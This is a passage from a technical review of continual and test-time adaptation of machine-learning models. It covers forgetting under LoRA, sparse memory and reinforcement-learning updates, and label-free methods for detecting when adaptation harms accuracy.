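log P_new(y|x) ≈ log P(y|x) + η · ⟨∇ log P(x), ∇ log P(y|x)⟩

The last term is positive only if the changes that make the question more likely also tend to make the right answer more likely. This held in 98.75% of 400 batches of questions with known answers.

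TLM also selects inputs in the opposite way to EATA. It skips questions with perplexity below about 20, because the model already predicts them well. Among the rest, it gives more weight to those with higher perplexity. Garbled text would also have high perplexity, so a stream with many corrupted messages could be a problem.

To measure forgetting, the researchers adapted Llama 3.1 8B to the four subjects and tested it on GSM8K. LoRA preserved more of the model's mathematical ability than updating all the weights did. This test covers only one of the many abilities the model could have lost.

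### Time series, with a few labels for each condition

A factory might use a model to detect faults in bearings from sensor readings. The readings change with the machine's load and speed, and earlier operating conditions recur. Abeywickrama, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *Recurrent Domain Incremental Adaptation of Time-Series Foundation Models*. They started with a frozen pretrained model, Sundial, and a linear classifier trained on one source condition. New conditions then arrived one at a time, each with a small labelled sample, such as 5% of the training data for bearings. After each update, they tested the system on every condition so far without telling it which condition an input came from.

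Their method, PACT, divides Sundial's feature space into regions and learns a small correction for each region under each new condition. For an input with features z, the classifier receives

ẑ = z + Σ π_d(z) · B_d A_d z

where the sum runs over the new conditions learned so far. A gate, which is a small network, chooses the weights π_d, and can also leave z uncorrected. Sundial, the classifier and the earlier corrections never change. PACT retrains only the gate after each new condition, using stored features from all the conditions.

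The next table shows how well PACT kept its performance on the source condition. The scores are macro-F1 out of 100, which balances missed cases against false alarms and counts every class equally. The numbered columns give the score after each update. Besides bearings, the data cover people's activities (WISDM, HHAR and UCI-HAR) and sleep stages (Sleep-EDF). In these four datasets, each new condition is a new person.

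| Dataset | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearings | 98.76 | 98.70 | 98.74 | 98.74 | – | – | – | – | – |
| WISDM | 93.45 | 93.48 | 93.06 | 92.95 | 92.76 | 92.93 | 92.73 | 92.33 | 92.05 |
| HHAR | 96.73 | 96.60 | 96.53 | 96.68 | 96.64 | 96.64 | 96.73 | 96.49 | 96.63 |
| UCI-HAR | 93.57 | 90.67 | 89.96 | 88.86 | 86.89 | 88.30 | 87.65 | 88.65 | 87.41 |
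| Sleep-EDF | 75.91 | 76.02 | 75.67 | 75.81 | 75.67 | 75.48 | 75.61 | 75.38 | 75.77 |

The two comparison methods lost more source macro-F1. One retrained the classifier on each new sample, and the other, replay, also trained on stored features and labels from earlier conditions. These are the points each method had lost by the end.

| Method | Bearings | WISDM | HHAR | UCI-HAR | Sleep-EDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
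| PACT | 0.0 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| Replay | 0.3 | 10.2 | 1.1 | 9.6 | 4.4 |
| Retrained classifier | 31.8 | 34.7 | 10.4 | 38.1 | 15.3 |

Correct labels don't prevent forgetting, since retraining only the classifier on them still lost 10 to 38 points. PACT's 6-point loss on UCI-HAR must come from the gate, because adaptation overwrote nothing else that affects source inputs. The gate left most of the weight on the uncorrected features for 99.9% of source inputs in a bearing stream, but for only 78% on UCI-HAR. PACT therefore has the same difficulty as ReservoirTTA, which must also recognize a condition before it can use what it learned under it.

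Remembering the source best didn't always give the best overall result. Replay averaged about 3 points higher than PACT across all conditions on HHAR and UCI-HAR. The study tests recurrence mainly by retesting old conditions. In two simulated returns on bearings, PACT scored 97.5 on one condition after learning two others, and 91.4 on another after learning one more.

The same study tested Tent, MAPU and ACCUP, which use no labels. All three scored below the frozen model on all five datasets. On UCI-HAR, the frozen model averaged 50.2 across all conditions, and Tent averaged 24.7.

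### Speech, with transcripts

Bañeras-Roux, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Speech-Text Gap with Limited Audio for Effective Domain Adaptation*, found forgetting even when the new data resembled part of the original training data. Their recognizer uses a speech encoder and a projector to convert sound into input for a language model, Llama 3.2 3B, which produces the text. They trained it on speech about banking, insurance and healthcare, then adapted it to more banking speech by updating only LoRA matrices in the language model. Before adaptation, it got 12.8% of words wrong on the original mix and 8.0% on the banking test.

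Training on banking audio paired with transcripts reduced banking errors but raised errors on the original mix. Training on transcripts alone, or on transcripts with some audio (mixed training), also reduced banking errors and raised errors on the original mix less. The forgetting test used a fifth of the banking audio. With all the banking audio, paired training reduced the banking error to 4.55% and mixed training to 4.19%, compared with 6.38% for transcripts alone.

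Rehearsing the old data may explain most of the protection in the text-only and mixed versions. Half of every batch in those versions came from the original domains, whereas paired training used only banking data, so the comparison doesn't establish that audio causes forgetting. The study also tested only transcription, so it doesn't show whether Llama lost other abilities.

### Teaching language models new facts

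Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, taught 1,000 facts, one after another, to a model with 1.3 billion weights. The facts were true, so the training text itself supplied the right answers. They then tested the model on general-knowledge questions from NaturalQuestions. Its score fell by 89% when they had updated all the weights, by 71% with LoRA, and by 11% with their own method, though the model learned about the same amount in each case.

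The method replaces one layer of the network with a table of a million memory slots, of which each token reads only a few dozen or so. Updating every slot that a fact reads still causes forgetting, because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. The method therefore gives each slot i a score

s_i = r_i · log[(N + 1) / (b_i + 1)]

where r_i is the slot's share of all reads in the current batch, and b_i is how many of N = 1,000 batches of ordinary text also read it. A slot with 1% of the reads that appears in 9 ordinary batches scores 0.046. One with 5% of the reads that appears in 999 of them scores 0.00005. Only the 500 highest-scoring slots change.

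The sparse method used a different optimizer from the others, so the comparison isn't perfectly even. Lin and colleagues report that the sparse method also forgot less when it used the same optimizer as the others.

Later work added memory slots to models pretrained without them. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), sparse updates caused little forgetting, while updating all the weights severely damaged performance on GSM8K. In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (2026), Gupta, Shah and colleagues trained a model with half a billion weights on medical exam questions. Sparse updates raised its exam score by 2.5 points and changed two measures of general ability by about a point at most. LoRA and full updates raised the exam score more but clearly lowered both measures, so some of the stability of sparse updates here may come from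 learning less.

SEAL, from *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), has a model write its own training data. The model lists some implications of a passage and then trains on them with LoRA. This update needs no labels, but the model first learns to write good lists through reinforcement learning, which does need labels. It rewards lists that help the model answer questions about the passage without seeing it. With Qwen 2.5 7B, accuracy on such questions was 32.7% before any update, 33.5% after training on the passage alone and 47.0% with SEAL.

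The researchers then updated the model on a series of passages and retested it on the earlier ones. Its accuracy declined gradually but didn't collapse completely. The researchers hadn't optimized SEAL to retain anything, and they tested only the earlier passages, not general abilities. *STABLE* (2025) proposes checking each of SEAL's updates before accepting it, and rejecting or shrinking those that would cause too much forgetting.

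### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce given answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and learns from a reward. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used each method to teach Qwen 2.5 3B mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge, common sense, following instructions and coding. With reinforcement learning, the benchmark scores barely changed as the model got better at the new task. With supervised fine-tuning, the scores fell, most sharply when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses on the benchmarks. A robot model that learned to pick up a can showed the same difference when tested on opening and closing drawers.

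The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from those of the original model. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this as

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y|x) · log[π₀(y|x) / π(y|x)]

averaged over inputs x, where π₀ and π give the original and updated models' probabilities for each answer y. In a small experiment with images of digits and clothes, this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The change in the weights, scaled by importance as in elastic weight consolidation, explained 58%. In the language models, the divergence explained 71%.

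Suppose the original model gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 to two correct answers, and 0.2 to wrong ones. If it is trained only on its own correct answers, the two probabilities rise to 0.75 and 0.25, so the first answer is still three times as likely as the second. If it is instead fine-tuned on a teacher's examples that always use the second answer, nearly all the probability moves to that answer. Both models would then be always or almost always right, but the one trained on the teacher's examples would have changed much more.

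Two further experiments support this explanation. Training a model only on its own correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones, preserved old abilities about as well as full reinforcement learning. In the digit experiment, supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers closest to the original model's caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Forgetting therefore seems to depend on which answers the model learns from rather than on the training algorithm.

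The rewards in these experiments came from checking whether the model had succeeded. A model that grades its own answers can still collapse, so these results don't support using Tent, which also learns from its own outputs. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know whether the relationship holds for the largest models.

### Streams dominated by one kind of request

A language model has no fixed list of classes, but the data it receives can still be skewed. A customer-service model might receive almost nothing but refund requests for a week. If it updates on them, it could get worse at everything else.

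The clearest test of skew comes from labelled time series. Abeywickrama and colleagues kept the number of labelled examples the same but drew 85% of them from one class. PACT's average score fell by 9.1 points on bearings and 1.4 on UCI-HAR. When they left out one class completely, PACT still recognized 99.5% of that class's cases on bearings, but only 15.4% on UCI-HAR. When they left out a different class, which they tried on only one stream per dataset, the figures were 13.8% and 1.6%. The harm can be severe, but it depends heavily on the class and the data.

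For language models, the evidence that narrow data worsens forgetting is only suggestive. Lin and colleagues filled each batch with 64 paraphrases of a single fact, and both full updates and LoRA forgot a great deal. Both did much better in a second experiment with more varied text from documents, although they still forgot. But that text also differed in content and came in longer passages, so the improvement can't be attributed to variety alone. The test-time learning experiments used one subject at a time and didn't compare this with a mixture. A proper test would train on the same number of requests, with subjects mixed in different proportions, and then measure the same unrelated abilities.

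### Leaving the weights unchanged

An operator can also give a model new information without updating its weights, by putting the information in the prompt or in an external memory that the model consults. Nothing stored in the weights is lost, and deleting the information restores the original behavior.

The SEAL experiments show both sides of the choice between prompting and updating weights. The researchers picked passages that the model could already understand when they were in its prompt, so prompting would have been simpler as long as the passages fit. But on eight visual puzzles, a small Llama model solved none from examples in its prompt, while 72.5% of SEAL's attempts succeeded after weight updates. That comparison is biased toward updates because the researchers chose puzzles that the model could solve after suitable training.

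Huang and colleagues make a broader comparison, using CLIP without labels. The table gives average accuracy (%) on three groups of data: changed versions of ImageNet, such as sketches; ten specialized datasets, such as types of aircraft; and ImageNet-C.

| Method | What it changes | Changed ImageNet | Specialized | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen CLIP | Nothing | 57.2 | 63.8 | 25.5 |
| Tent | Normalization weights | 57.6 | 64.3 | 26.9 |
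| DeYO | Normalization weights | 57.9 | 64.3 | 35.0 |
| TDA | Memory of image features | 58.5 | 66.5 | 27.9 |
| OnZeta | Running class estimates | 59.9 | 69.4 | 29.4 |
| BCA | Running class statistics | 57.6 | 63.2 | 3.9 |

TDA stores features from images that CLIP classified confidently. It then combines CLIP's prediction for a new image with the predictions for the most similar stored images. This kind of method did best on the specialized datasets, probably because earlier images show what an unfamiliar class looks like. Updating normalization weights worked better on ImageNet-C, where noise and blur distort the features.

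BCA's 3.9% on ImageNet-C shows that frozen weights don't guarantee good predictions. An external memory can accumulate errors, just as a model's weights can. But an operator can restore the original CLIP by clearing BCA's statistics, without keeping a second copy of the model.

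## How can an operator tell, without labels, whether adaptation is doing harm?

Entropy minimization lowers entropy whether or not it is helping, so an operator can't use the training loss as a warning of harm. In the class-sorted runs of Boudiaf and colleagues, only the accuracy curves, which require labels, clearly separated the good learning rate from the two bad ones.

An operator could easily end up with a bad run by using settings tuned on a different kind of data. One study tuned Tent on each of 12 scenarios and applied the settings to all the others. The scenarios combined three versions of ImageNet data with an even or uneven class mix and a shuffled or unshuffled order. The worst mismatch between settings and scenario lowered accuracy by 66 points.

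They also chose the settings with the best average over all 12 scenarios and used them unchanged on seven new scenarios. On the ResNet-50 used for tuning, Tent averaged 49.7%, against 52.1% for the frozen model. On another release of ResNet-50, trained only slightly differently, Tent averaged 28.5% and the frozen model 53.4%. Installing a new release of the source model could therefore make well-tested settings unsafe.

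### Choosing settings without test labels

*Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (Cygert, Sójka and colleagues, 2024) points out that most papers list their final settings without saying how they were chosen. If researchers use the test labels to choose settings, a run that collapsed at a bad learning rate never appears in the results table. This practice also favors methods with more settings, since each setting is another way to fit the test data.

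Cygert and colleagues tried 8 to 16 combinations of settings for each of six methods on five datasets, and compared several ways of choosing a combination. One was to keep the settings that left the model most accurate on clean labelled images. Another was to copy the settings that worked best on a different labelled benchmark. The other two in the table need no labels. One picks the settings whose predictions change least when the images are slightly altered (consistency), and the other picks the settings whose predictions have the lowest entropy. The table gives the resulting accuracies in per cent.

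| Method and dataset | Frozen | All test labels | 100 test labels | Clean accuracy | Other benchmark | Consistency | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent, CIFAR100-C | 53.6 | 60.2 | 59.2 | 59.9 | 59.6 | 59.6 | 5.3 |
| EATA, CIFAR100-C | 53.6 | 62.4 | 62.0 | 61.8 | 61.9 | 58.6 | 21.0 |
| Tent, ImageNet-C | 18.0 | 31.4 | 30.3 | 28.0 | 31.1 | 29.8 | 1.5 |
| EATA, ImageNet-C | 18.0 | 36.0 | 32.3 | 28.9 | 14.6 | 23.4 | 2.0 |

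Choosing settings by entropy worked very badly because it favored those closest to collapse. The other criteria often came within a few points of tuning with all the labels, but each failed in at least one case. EATA's best result on ImageNet-C was 36.0%, while its median combination of settings scored 18.7%, barely above the frozen model. *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (2025) likewise warns that, on medical images, entropy and consistency fluctuate too much to give stable results across hospitals.

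Settings chosen with 100 labelled test images came within 1 point of the best in 20 of the 30 cases. But on ImageNetV2, a set of newly collected photographs, four of the six methods scored slightly below the frozen model when tuned this way. Those four could have gained only about 0.2 points, far too little to detect with 100 labels. A small labelled sample can help an operator avoid terrible settings, but it may not show whether adaptation is worthwhile.

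Choosing settings was harder on longer streams. When Cygert and colleagues tested Tent on a stream that repeated CIFAR100-C ten times, it scored 28.7% with settings copied from another benchmark and 60.4% with the best settings.

### When the evidence fits both answers

Even a better criterion can't always detect harm without labels. Jhawar and Wang (2026), in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?*, prove that if two equally likely situations produce the same evidence but call for different actions, any rule based on that evidence will choose wrongly at least half the time.

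They illustrate the difficulty with a single feature. Suppose it averages +2 for cars and −2 for pedestrians, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class, and the model puts the boundary at 0. The model adapts by moving the boundary to the mean of the unlabelled inputs. If that mean rises from 0 to +1, the rise has at least two possible causes, and the formulas give these errors for a large batch.

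| Cause | Frozen model's error | Adapted model's error |
|---|---|---|
| Every value has risen by 1 | 8.0% | 2.3% |
| Cars now make up 75% of objects | 2.3% | 11.9% |

If cars have become more common, the best boundary is slightly below 0, so adaptation moves it in the wrong direction. The full distribution of values would distinguish these two causes, since its peaks move only in the first case. More detailed evidence can't help when the inputs themselves fit both explanations, as with the narrow and wide objects earlier.

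Even when every value has shifted, the batch mean is noisy, so adapting helps only if the shift is larger than about √(μ² + σ²)/√n, where n is the number of inputs. Here μ is 2 and σ is 1, so the threshold is 0.28 for 64 inputs and 0.56 for 16.

On CIFAR-100-C and DomainNet-126, Jhawar and Wang found that reordering the same images could also change which of five options, including keeping the frozen model, was best. A summary that ignores order can't reflect that change. This could limit tools such as *MORPHEUS*, which predicts the most accurate adaptation method from the source model's outputs before adaptation begins. Summaries that tracked the outputs over successive stretches of the stream did better in some of Jhawar and Wang's tests, but not all.

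### What the simple checks miss

An operator who can store a few hundred labelled clean examples can periodically run the adapted model on them. This tests directly for forgetting, and a traffic jam can't distort the result because the stored examples' class mix is fixed. If adapting to a run of cars has shifted the decision boundary so that the model mistakes pedestrians for cars, its accuracy on the stored pedestrians will drop. But the check doesn't measure accuracy in fog. It also misses harm from the current batch's statistics if the stored examples are run as a separate, balanced batch.

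An operator can also compare the adapted model with a frozen copy on the inputs that actually arrive. If the two disagree on 3% of inputs, adaptation can't have lowered accuracy on them by more than 3 points, because the models are right or wrong together on the rest. A disagreement of 40% is much less informative, since adaptation may have corrected those predictions or made them wrong. *Should This Case Be Adapted?* (2026) looks for more information in the shape of the regions where the two models label an image differently. It also describes AETTA, which estimates accuracy from how much predictions vary when parts of the network are randomly switched off.

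Predictions concentrated on a few classes can be a sign that the model has collapsed. Lim and colleagues found a correlation of 0.88 between their concentration measure and ETA's accuracy on CCC-Hard. But real class skew also concentrates predictions, so an operator could mistake it for collapse. The measure would also fail to detect a model that spreads its mistakes evenly over the classes.

### An alarm with a limit on false alarms

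*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) offers an alarm with a statistical guarantee. The alarm should sound only if the adapted model's average error since the stream began exceeds the source model's error on clean data by more than a chosen tolerance, such as 5 points.

Without labels, they count uncertain predictions, meaning those whose highest class probability is below some threshold. As shares of all inputs,

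error = uncertain − uncertain but right + confident but wrong

Only the first term on the right is observable in the stream. Schirmer and colleagues replace the second with its value on labelled clean examples and leave out the third, which gives, in essence, a lower bound:

error ≥ uncertain (stream) − uncertain but right (clean data)

The alarm works as follows.

1. Before deployment, set aside 1,000 labelled clean examples and calculate an upper limit for the source model's error.
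2. After each update, run the adapted model on those examples and choose the probability threshold that best separates its wrong answers from its right ones.
3. Count the uncertain predictions in the new batch and update the average lower bound, with a margin for sampling error that is valid at every step at once.
4. Sound the alarm if the lower bound exceeds the upper limit from step 1 plus the tolerance.

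Suppose the source model's error is 20% and, on clean data, 5% of its predictions are uncertain but correct. If 45% of predictions in fog are uncertain, the adapted model's error is at least 45% − 5% = 40%. That is well above the permitted 25%, so the alarm sounds once the sampling margins are small enough.

The bound is valid if the share of uncertain but correct predictions in the stream exceeds its value on clean data by no more than the share of confident mistakes. If this condition holds, the chance of a false alarm at any point in the stream is at most 20% with the settings Schirmer and colleagues used. Checking the condition requires labels from the stream. Schirmer and colleagues checked it and found that it usually held for adapted models, with slight violations near the start of some streams.

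With heavy Gaussian noise, the alarm sounded within 25 steps for every adaptation method tested. It stayed silent on clean ImageNet images, and on satellite images where the error rose but remained within the limit. It also sounded soon after Tent collapsed at a learning rate deliberately set too high. A collapsed model can be very confident, but it also misclassifies nearly all the clean examples, so step 2 should set the threshold high enough to count nearly every prediction as uncertain. A simple check of clean accuracy would probably have caught this collapse too.

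The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures. A model that is right on clean images but confidently wrong in fog might never trigger the alarm. For methods that adapt only a network's last layer, the bound was so loose that the alarm failed under severe shifts. Schirmer and colleagues fixed this by replacing uncertainty with the distance to the nearest class prototype.

The alarm also doesn't compare the adapted model with the frozen one on the same inputs, so it can show that a model has become too inaccurate but not whether adaptation is the cause. When Schirmer and colleagues gradually increased the noise, Tent kept the error within the limit for longer than the frozen model did, but the alarm eventually sounded for Tent too. Switching adaptation off at that point could have increased the error.

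The alarm uses an average over the whole stream, so it can be slow to detect late damage. If the error has been 20% for 10,000 batches and then jumps to 60%, the average takes about 1,400 more batches to pass 25%, or about 50 minutes at 30 objects a second.

### Does the guarantee survive label shift?

Schirmer and colleagues make no assumption about the kind of shift, but a new class mix can break a condition their guarantee requires. Suppose that predictions are uncertain but right for 15% of pedestrians and 2% of cars. Such predictions make up 8.5% of the total in balanced clean data, but 13.7% on a street where 90% of objects are pedestrians, although the model handles each class as before. If confident mistakes make up 3% of predictions, the condition holds only up to 11.5%, so the guarantee no longer applies. In a traffic jam with 90% cars, the share is 3.3% and the condition holds.

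A traffic jam causes a different problem. The method assumes that inputs are independent, but a hundred views of the same few cars provide much less evidence than views of a hundred different cars.

### Updates that shrink when nothing has shifted

*Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (Bar, Shaer and Romano, 2024) introduces POEM, a method that uses a statistical test to control the updates. POEM compares the entropy of each prediction with the source model's entropies on unlabelled clean inputs. Let u be the share of clean entropies below the new one. If the data hasn't shifted, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

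POEM turns this into a betting game. It starts with a wealth S of 1 and updates it after each input:

S ← S · [1 + ε · (u − 0.5)]

The stake ε is set from earlier results, before u is known, and lies between −2 and 2. With ε = 1, a u of 0.9 multiplies the wealth by 1.4, and a u of 0.2 multiplies it by 0.7. If nothing has shifted, no betting strategy increases the wealth on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so a large increase is evidence of a shift.

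The same stake determines a target for the model's entropy:

u_target = ½ε · u² + (1 − ε/2) · u

With ε = 1 and u = 0.9, the target is 0.855, so the update makes the prediction slightly more confident. If ε is 0, the target equals u and the update leaves the prediction unchanged. If predictions have become more confident than they were on clean data, ε becomes negative and the target rises, which should counteract the drift towards certainty seen in collapse.

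On ordinary ImageNet images, POEM and the older methods were all about as accurate as the source model, but POEM changed the weights less. On ImageNet-C at the highest severity, a vision transformer scored 67.4% with POEM, 64.1% with EATA and 51.7% without adaptation. Bar and colleagues found that POEM performed about as well as strong older methods on longer streams.

Bar and colleagues acknowledge that this protection doesn't extend to label shift. Suppose u averages 0.7 for pedestrians and 0.3 for cars. A balanced stream averages 0.5, but one with 90% pedestrians averages 0.66. POEM's test would detect a shift, and POEM would start changing weights that need no change. Bar and colleagues suggest balancing the inputs as NOTE does, or reweighting the clean entropies to match the new class mix, but that mix is hard to estimate when the inputs have changed too. The test also doesn't guarantee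 that an update improves accuracy, because a model can have a normal range of entropies and still be wrong.

### Spending a few labels well

When unlabelled data can't show whether adaptation is doing harm, an operator can label a few inputs from the stream. The most useful inputs to label are those on which the adapted and frozen models disagree. Suppose they disagree on 20% of inputs, and the frozen model is right on 60% of those and the adapted model on 30%. Adaptation then lowers accuracy by 6 percentage points. Labelling 50 randomly chosen disagreements would usually show which model is better, whereas a random sample of the whole stream would need about 250 labels for similar precision.

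*When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents PORTAL, a method that uses this idea to choose among several sets of predictions for each batch. PORTAL stops collecting labels once more labels couldn't change the choice or wouldn't be worth collecting. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, one adaptation method worked well until the researchers grouped the images by class. It then scored 22.6%, while the unchanged model scored 50.9%. PORTAL, which could choose either of these or other options, scored 51.3%.

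The labelled inputs must be representative of the rest of the stream. Suppose the better model leads by 5 points, and the difference between the models on a single input has a standard deviation of 50 points. Zhang and colleagues' formula then gives a 31% chance of picking the worse model with 25 random labels and a 2% chance with 400. If the choice of inputs biases the comparison by 8 points against the better model, the same increase in labels raises that chance from 62% to 88%, because it reduces the noise but not the bias.

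Labels collected for training may be unsuitable for monitoring if the inputs weren't chosen at random. *WISE-ATTA* (Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer, 2026) trains on at most one label for every two batches. It chooses batches with many confident predictions and, within them, the input whose prediction has moved furthest from its recent average, so the labelled inputs are far from a random sample. On ImageNet-K, this reduced the error to 57.2%, compared with 58.0% for a method that used twice as many labels. Even at this low rate, a car that classifies 30 objects a second would need over 800 labels an hour.

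### When the frozen model is the better choice

An operator can also test each update before accepting it, but this may only limit the harm. In *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026), 200 steps of label-free updates multiplied a radio model's estimation error by 1.2 to 5.4. An acceptance test rejected 91 of 147 attempted updates. With the test, updating raised the error by at most about 10% compared with the same system without updates. No adaptation strategy consistently beat the system without updates, so the test mostly limited harm that the operator could have avoided by not updating.

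Whether adaptation is worth running depends on how often it helps. Suppose it raises accuracy in fog by g points, lowers it in clear weather by l points, and a share s of all inputs is foggy. The average change is

s · g − (1 − s) · l

which is zero when s = l/(g + l). As an invented example, let the frozen model score 76% in clear weather and 40% in fog, and the adapted model 70% and 58%. Then g is 18, l is 6 and the break-even share is 25%. If 10% of inputs are foggy, adaptation lowers average accuracy by 3.6 points. If 40% are, it raises it by 3.6 points.

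An operator can estimate l from the stored clean examples, but estimating g requires labelled images from real fog, or a guess based on artificial fog. If the true gain is only 6 points, the break-even share rises to 50%. Some mistakes may also be more harmful than others. If a mistake in clear weather is twice as harmful as one in fog, perhaps because the car is moving faster, l counts double and the break-even share in the original example becomes 40%.

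The calculation should also include the risk of collapse. With 40% fog, the frozen model averages 61.6% and the adapted model 65.2%. If a collapsed model scores 5%, adaptation loses its advantage once the model spends more than about 6% of its time collapsed, or 86 minutes a day. With an alarm that takes 50 minutes to respond, adaptation would still come out ahead with one collapse a day, but two would make it worse than keeping the model frozen.

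An operator with enough memory can keep both models and choose between them for each input. If all errors are equally serious and the adapted model has not collapsed, the same break-even point applies to each input. The adapted model is the better choice when the input is more than 25% likely to be foggy, and the frozen model is better otherwise.
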